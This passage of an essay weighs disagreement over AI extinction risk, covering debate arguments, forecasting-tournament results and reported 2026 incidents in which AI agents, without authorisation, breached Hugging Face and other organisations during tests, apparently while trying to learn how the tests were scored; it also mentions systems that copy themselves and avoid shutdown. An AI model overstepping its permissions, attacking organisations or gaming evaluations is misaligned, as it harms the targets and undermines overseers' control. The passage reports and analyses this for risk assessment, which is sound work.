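| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions made up the rest. Claims about present facts were the most common kind of premise, but about two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts.

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about the risk from AI. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks well-behaved AI systems will protect people from bad ones, much as a spam filter protects an inbox. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and doesn't think we would get a second chance after a serious failure. We will eventually see how gradually AI improves. It is harder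 to find out whether people could recover from a serious failure, because a direct test would require one to happen.

Across all the AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. That fits the idea that worried people use longer arguments, but the difference is less than half a premise.

The finding about values calls for some caution, because the models had to infer values that speakers left unstated and could have missed some. Koçak and her co-authors respond that the 2023 adversarial collaboration also found that values were not the main source of disagreement. But participants in that study were looking for questions that would be answered by 2030, and hardly any disagreement about values would take that form. The podcast analysis also covers only the reasons people gave in public, which may not be the ones that persuaded them.

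### When the demonstrations arrived

The sceptics in the 2023 study said that theoretical arguments didn't persuade them but that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would. By 2026, some serious incidents had occurred. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) described a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which a swarm of OpenAI's own agents had probably carried out. The Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had found similar breaches by its models. No one had authorised the agents to attack any of these organisations.

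It isn't clear that these incidents answer the question about METR. That question was about a system that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, which is different from breaking into a company during a test. METR investigated the OpenAI case and thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. A sceptic could see this as a badly contained test, and a concerned researcher as the sort of behaviour she had warned about.

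Both groups should ask what probability they would have given in 2023 to such an incident, first assuming that AI would cause a catastrophe and then assuming that it wouldn't. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12 percent decides that the incidents were five times as probable on the first assumption. He should raise his estimate to about 0.6 percent. That is a large change for him but still far below the concerned group's 20 percent, so they might think he hadn't updated even if he had done so correctly. The 2023 forecasts can't show whether the sceptics have changed their estimates since. The obvious way to find out is to ask the same eleven people the same question again.

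### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

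| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they aren't independent. If they were, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The true ratio is probably much closer to that of a single result.

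The assumption that the world changes slowly was more accurate in other areas. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change.

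Within the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks. The tournament record also doesn't measure the accuracy of the two groups from 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, but the institute recruited the concerned participants separately. Underestimating the speed of AI progress doesn't refute the sceptics' main reasons for doubt. They already expected very capable AI by 2100, and an AI winning a mathematics medal is little evidence about whether such a system would try to kill everyone or could succeed.

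More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.
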